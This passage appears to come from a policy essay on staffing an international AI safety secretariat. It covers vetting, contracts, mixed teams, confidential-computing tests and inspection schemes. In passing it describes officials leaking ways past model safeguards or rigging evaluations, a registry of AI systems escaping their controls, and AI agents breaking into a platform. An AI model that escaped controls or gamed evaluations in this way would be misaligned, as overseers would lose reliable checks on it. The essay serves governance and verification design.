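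*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar structure, but its council would start with only two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to appoint or recall the Director-General, and each could veto any decision of the technical staff.

The draft's most specific personnel rules cover people who would not be international civil servants. It bans training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC". The two governments would also place auditors inside organizations that might be doing forbidden research.

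Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 33 arms control treaties and concluded that an AI treaty needs its own inspectorate. They leave "how to staff it professionally" to future work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a five-phase path in which national AI institutes would first test models, then share data and methods, and the new agency would eventually audit data centres. An agency that grew this way would probably start with people on loan from national institutes, as UNSCOM did with its weapons experts.

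### What a disloyal official could do in each job

An AI safety secretariat could summarize public science, test models before their release, or inspect data centres and developers. An official who secretly worked for a rival government would have different opportunities in each job.

| Job | What she could leak | What she could distort |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing public science | Draft findings, before other governments see them | The choice of studies and the wording of risks |
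| Testing unreleased models | The model's abilities, ways past its safeguards, the test questions | Which tests to run and how to read an unclear result |
| Inspecting data centres and developers | Code, the layout and security of a site, what inspectors suspect | Which records to check and whether to report an anomaly |

The UN's scientific panel already does the first job. In September 2026 it published a brief on AI agents after OpenAI's agents had broken into the online platform Hugging Face, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Someone with an early copy could have warned OpenAI or Washington about the criticism, but the copy would have been no use after the brief came out.

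Testing gives a disloyal official much more to sell and makes disloyalty easier to hide. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that small changes to a test's prompts can significantly change the result. A tester could therefore choose, from several defensible prompts, the one that makes a compatriot's model look harmless, and her colleagues would have trouble calling it fraud. She could also pass the questions to the developer, who could train the model to answer them. The scientists' registry would create similar secrets because they want it to become public only eventually, and until then its staff would hold a list of the ways AI systems had escaped their controls.

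Inspectors would see the most. Under Article IV of the *If Anyone Builds It* proposal, developers would hand over all the code for a planned training run and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data, with a log of who looked at what and safeguards against copying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests limiting access further, so that inspectors could confirm that no forbidden training was under way without learning exactly what the computers were doing. But an inspector could still remember how a site was guarded, which no log would record, or warn a state that her team suspected a particular building. Since the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, governments will also wonder whether a list of data centres could be used to choose targets.

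### Contracts and consent

Career contracts have the best record of protecting officials from governments. When the United States wanted American officials out of the UN in 1953, those with permanent contracts won in court and nearly all those with temporary ones lost. Secondment has the worst record, because the Soviet mission could decide what its seconded officials earned and where they worked next.

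The drawback of a career contract is that expertise in AI goes out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI changes on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely apply. An expert hired for life in 2027 might understand little about the systems of 2040. Borrowing staff is also faster than hiring them, as UNSCOM found.

A single term of about seven years, with no renewal, would partly avoid both problems. No government could reward the official with an extension, and new people would keep arriving. As at the OPCW, though, an official near the end of her term would depend on her next employer, which might be her government or a company she had inspected. The secretariat could pay her for a year after she leaves, on condition that she works for neither. By the end of that year, much of what she knows about a model would be obsolete,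 although most of what she knows about a building would still be current.

Governments will also want a say in who goes. A state with no say might forbid its specialists to apply, which would leave the secretariat with emigrants whom that state regards as enemies. The state would then be no more likely to believe the findings. But the Yakimetz case shows the danger of letting a government withhold consent repeatedly. The secretariat could ask for consent once, when it hires someone from government service, and not for extensions, promotions or resignations. The UN's present rules, which require the mission's agreement before every extension of a secondment, would be a poor model.

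### Who does the vetting

A home government knows more about its citizens than any international organization can find out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, help AI companies guard against disloyal employees and that the government formally sponsor security clearances for their staff. That is reasonable for an American company, but if the secretariat relied on the same agencies, Washington would in effect choose its American staff, as it tried to do under Truman's order. Beijing could then claim the same right over Chinese staff.

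The secretariat could run its own vetting office, staffed by officials from several countries, to look for undisclosed employers, payments and obligations. Governments could send it warnings but would receive no intelligence in return, the rule Blix adopted at UNMOVIC. The office would have to show an applicant any allegation in enough detail for her to answer it. It would ask whether she had taken outside orders or hidden any ties, and would not consider her opinions or party membership.

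Such an office would work much better for some nationalities than for others. It could check a Canadian applicant against court records, company registers and former employers, but the Chinese state controls many of the records it would need to check an applicant from China. It would have to accept many Chinese applicants on thin evidence or turn most of them away, which would in effect exclude them by nationality. Vetting also covers only the past. An honest official can pass every check and still have to choose between her duties and her parents' safety two years later, when the police visit them.

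### A state's right to refuse individuals

Some states would never have admitted IAEA inspectors without a right to refuse individuals, but Iran used that right in 2023 to remove some of the most experienced. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter version for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the visit would have to approve the inspectors, and the inspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours. That is too little time to negotiate over names, so the technical body would need to keep lists of inspectors approved in advance. If a state could strike names at any time, it could empty its list as soon as it expected a visit.

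The OPCW's rule against objecting to inspectors after notice of an inspection would prevent this. A limit on how many inspectors a state can reject would also help. Each state might reject up to a tenth of the pool in any year without giving reasons, but it would need evidence to reject more and could never reject all the nationals of another state. But a government that truly believes an inspector is a spy, and has used up its refusals, may close the site instead.

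### Mixed teams: a worked illustration

Mixed teams are the usual answer to bias, and a simple calculation with invented numbers shows how far they help. Suppose a secretariat has 200 staff, including 30 from each of two rival states. A quarter of those 60 act on their governments' orders, and everyone else is honest. The secretariat picks teams of five at random.

Each seat then has a 7.5 per cent chance of going to someone acting on orders, 3.75 per cent for each state. The chance that all five members are honest is 0.925⁵, or about 68 per cent, so about 32 per cent of teams include at least one person acting on orders. The chance that a given state controls a majority, meaning at least three of the five seats, is about 10 × 0.0375³ × 0.9625², or 0.05 per cent (one team in 2,000).

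If one person can leak a file but it takes three to slant a finding, mixing protects findings about 650 times better than it protects secrets. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of files. Over ten separate files, the chance that at least one team includes someone acting on orders is 98 per cent. A government may worry only about the other side's agents, but the chance of encountering at least one of them is still 17 per cent for one file and 85 per cent for ten.

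| Assumption | At least one member acting on orders | Majority for one given state |
|---|---|---|
| One person in 30 from each rival acts on orders | 5% | 0 |
| A quarter do | 32% | 0.05% |
| Half do | 56% | 0.4% |
| All do | 83% | 2.7% |
| A quarter do, and each rival has exactly one seat on every team | 44% | 0 |
| One state has placed seven such people in a unit of 20, and teams come from that unit | 92% | 21% |

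The last row shows how much the result depends on random assignment. Governments do not place people at random. For decades, the Soviet Union held the department that served the Security Council. If one state's agents gather in the unit that tests cyber abilities, that state's chance of controlling a team there is about 400 times higher than in the basic case. The secretariat can prevent this by drawing lots for teams and limiting each nationality's share of every unit, not only of the whole staff.

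Reserving a seat for each rival removes any chance of a captured majority but makes leaks more likely. The calculation also assumes that the majority decides. If one person writes the report and nobody checks it, the chance that it serves a given state is 3.75 per cent. If the team must be unanimous, a single agent can block a finding, as a member of Khrushchev's troika could have done, and the chance that the team includes one is again 32 per cent.

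Balancing nationalities also takes time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was slow to fill posts, including senior ones, partly because of pressure to balance member states. By late 2025 it reportedly had 125 staff against a goal of 140, so the delay had not left it severely understaffed.

### Keeping rivals' nationals off some files

If one person can leak a file, the obvious response is to deny access to the people most likely to leak it. The US government tried this in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days.

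A secretariat knows its employees' nationalities and could apply such a rule while continuing to operate. Hammarskjöld wanted a narrow version for seconded officials. A permanent rule that covers whole nationalities is worse because it leaves honest staff idle, as happened in the UN department that Soviet officials ran.

Excluding rivals' nationals also protects less than it seems to. Suppose that the secretariat in the illustration keeps both rivals' nationals off a file, and that 2 per cent of the remaining 140 staff secretly work for one rival or the other. A team of five drawn from those staff has an almost 10 per cent chance of including at least one such person. The 2 per cent is another invented number, but the real figure need not be zero. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) plans for states that might spend billions of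 dollars to defeat an agreement's checks. A state with that budget can afford to recruit nationals of other countries, such as Norway.

The secretariat would also lose people who know how the most advanced models work. It could still use some of their knowledge if they help write the tests beforehand, without learning which model the team will test or seeing the detailed results.

### Pay, pensions and the right to stay

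Soviet officials surrendered their UN salaries, and the Chinese verbatim reporters faced losing their right to live in the United States along with their jobs. A secretariat can prevent the loss of residence by agreeing with its host country that staff and their families may stay for some years after the job ends, whatever the reason. Scher and colleagues propose that states offer asylum and travel documents to people who report violations, and to their families. The same protection could cover an official who reports receiving orders from her government. The host should preferably be neither rival, since Chinese staff in Shanghai or Americans in New York are within easy reach of their own authorities.

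Pay is a harder problem. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers who build the most advanced AI may earn from $500,000 to $3 million. Sixty specialists would cost at least $30 million a year at industry rates, compared with at most $7.8 million at inspectors' rates. Member states would resent paying an official several times what their ministers earn. But if the secretariat pays the usual rates, it will probably get people at the start of their careers who hope for a job with a company they are testing, or people whose governments quietly make up the difference.

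The secretariat could pay salaries and pensions only into accounts in the official's own name, and treat a government's demand for part of the money as a breach. The secretariat could not take the government to a staff court, but it could stop accepting that government's secondees. These measures would not protect an official whose family is still in the home country, and they would not have protected Meng Hongwei when he flew back to China.

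### Published reasons and repeatable tests

The safeguards so far concern the individual official, but outsiders can also check the work. Blix was able to contradict Colin Powell in public because he could explain what the satellite pictures did and did not prove. An AI secretariat could publish its test methods, the reasons for its findings, and the arguments of any member who disagreed.

Full publication has two drawbacks. Developers can prepare for a test they have read, and if a Chinese official's name appears under a finding against a Chinese company, her government knows whom to blame. Leaving dissents unsigned would protect her, but would also let a government's agent object to every unwelcome finding without consequence. A reasonable compromise is to publish the arguments without names and keep a signed record inside the secretariat, where an auditor could see whether anyone always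 sides with one government.

Best of all would be a test that each rival could repeat. Anyone can do this with models that companies release for download. For secret models, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests running only code that both sides have approved. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain how a technique called confidential computing would make this possible:

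1. The developer encrypts its model and the tester encrypts the questions.
2. Both sides read the program that will run the test and agree to it.
3. The chip runs only that program and shows neither side the other's data.
4. The program releases a very short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", so that little else can leak out with it.
5. The chip adds a digital signature, which confirms that the agreed program produced the answer.

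Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined. The difficulty between rival states is finding a chip both sides trust. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and that many chips have designers or manufacturers whom one side would not trust. China would hardly rely on an Nvidia chip to keep its secrets from Washington, and the United States would be just as reluctant to rely on one from Huawei.

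*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that rivals build a neutral data centre together, inspect all its equipment and use it for tests that neither side could look into. The developer would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code derived from its data that does not reveal them. When the data later entered the centre, the code would prove that the developer had not swapped them.

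This design needs fewer trusted people, but it still needs some. Staff must guard the neutral centre and replace its broken parts, and a disloyal engineer there could do more harm than a disloyal inspector, because every secret would pass through one building. The same concern applies to rerunning a developer's declared work at an agency facility, as *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It proposes. Repeating a test also cannot reveal that it measured the wrong thing.

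### What the advocates disagree about

Hammarskjöld's argument and some evidence from treaties support a neutral career staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international body in 47.4 per cent of cases, and bilateral treaties in 4.9 per cent. They argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political, though Iran has readily dismissed the IAEA's. More than half of the multilateral cases did without such inspectors, and the figures don't measure whether rivals believed the inspectors' findings.

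Others would let rivals inspect each other openly. Under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) describes how states might inspect each other's data centres in this way, and notes that the missile inspectors learned enough to verify the treaty without seeming to put many other secrets at risk. An inspector who openly works for her government has no oath of independence to betray, and that government has good reason to believe her.

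But a missile is easier to recognize than a dangerous training run, since the same computers can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector has to look at the code to tell which. The draft by Scher and colleagues accepts this, and its technical body would withhold nothing from Washington or Beijing. They acknowledge that sensitive information could leak but think a race to build superintelligence would be worse. Their two-power arrangement also gives smaller states nobody of their own to trust, and it would let either power hold up a harmless project in the other's territory by refusing to sign.

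Governments that exclude rivals' nationals, as the United States did with Anthropic's models, can answer that a biased finding can be corrected but a leak is permanent. The argument is strong where a single file could show an enemy how to defeat a model's safeguards. But the excluded state has no reason to accept the result, a problem that American tests of Chinese models have already had.

Harack, Trager and colleagues think checks based on people are quick to set up and useful alongside others, but doubt they are secure or reliable enough to support an agreement alone. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. In the 2025 study, he and colleagues estimated that serious political effort could produce a robust system within a few years, and that some devices outside the chips might take only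 months. Baker and colleagues are more worried about current chips.

Much of this disagreement is about timing. If two rivals signed an agreement next year, its first checks would have to rely on people, because nobody has built the neutral data centre. If they signed in five years, they might need far fewer inspectors. The rest is about whether a government is more afraid of losing secrets or of an unfair finding. A government that believes it is ahead in AI has more secrets to lose and will lean towards excluding rival nationals or relying on machines, while one that believes it is behind will care more about a fair finding and want its own people present.

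### A staffing scheme for public science

A body that summarizes published research should hire openly and mix nationalities, with no secret files and no exclusions. The UN panel's limit of two members per nationality is a good rule for the scientists, who can keep their usual jobs if they publish their funding. A small permanent secretariat on career contracts would support them. The secretariat should send the full draft to every government on the same day, so that a private copy would give almost no advantage.

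The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested that a UN report and an independent one might share advisers, experts or staff, but warned that linking them too closely could slow or compromise the independent report. Separate staffs would be safer, because readers could then detect a slant in one report by comparing it with the other.

Twenty officials at $130,000 each would cost only $2.6 million a year in salaries. Delay is the bigger drawback. Once all governments have the draft, any of them can lobby over it, and the scientists still have to wait for companies to publish what they know.

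### A staffing scheme for testing unreleased models

Secrets matter most here, so as few people as possible should see them. A core of about 60 testers would serve single seven-year terms at close to industry pay, and the secretariat would vet them itself. For each model, the secretariat would draw a small team by lot from staff who are not nationals of the developer's state or of that state's main rivals. The team would work on the developer's premises and take no copies away.

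Americans and Chinese would still write many of the questions. Each rival government could also submit its own tests, after staff of several nationalities had checked that the tests could not extract more than a short answer. Results would go to all member governments in a fixed form, without a description of how to defeat the safeguards. As confidential computing improves, the secretariat could let each rival government rerun the agreed tests.

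Salaries would cost about $30 million a year, and the paid year after each seven-year term would add roughly $4 million. The testers would be less expert, since the rule excludes many who know such models best. A fixed set of questions is also likely to miss a danger that nobody expected. An experienced tester notices when a model behaves strangely and investigates, but under this scheme she could report little of what she found. A government that received only "fail" might not believe it, and would need the rerun to be sure.

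### A staffing scheme for inspecting data centres and developers

Inspectors need to convince two governments that suspect each other, so each government should have someone present at inspections. The core team would be international civil servants on long single terms, who would decide the finding by majority vote. Each rival would add one observer who openly works for it. The observers could watch the inspectors choose sites and records at random, check the seals on cameras and attach a public comment to the finding, but they could not block it or read code.

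The secretariat would own and install all its equipment, a lesson from the American operation inside UNSCOM. States could reject a limited number of inspectors in advance, but none once an inspection was announced, and a fixed share of each team would have worked at similar sites before. The secretariat would tell governments whether a site complied, but would not describe its layout or defences. This last rule conflicts with the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would give the two powers everything.

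If ten data centres each needed as many inspectors as Votkinsk, the secretariat would have to employ 300 people, whose salaries would cost $39 million a year at $130,000 each. Cameras, seals and power meters could replace many of them, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The observers would still learn where the site is and how well its owner guards it. A state that fears an attack on its data centres might therefore refuse to admit them. It would then have to accept the inspectors' finding about its rival without having had its own people watch the inspection there.
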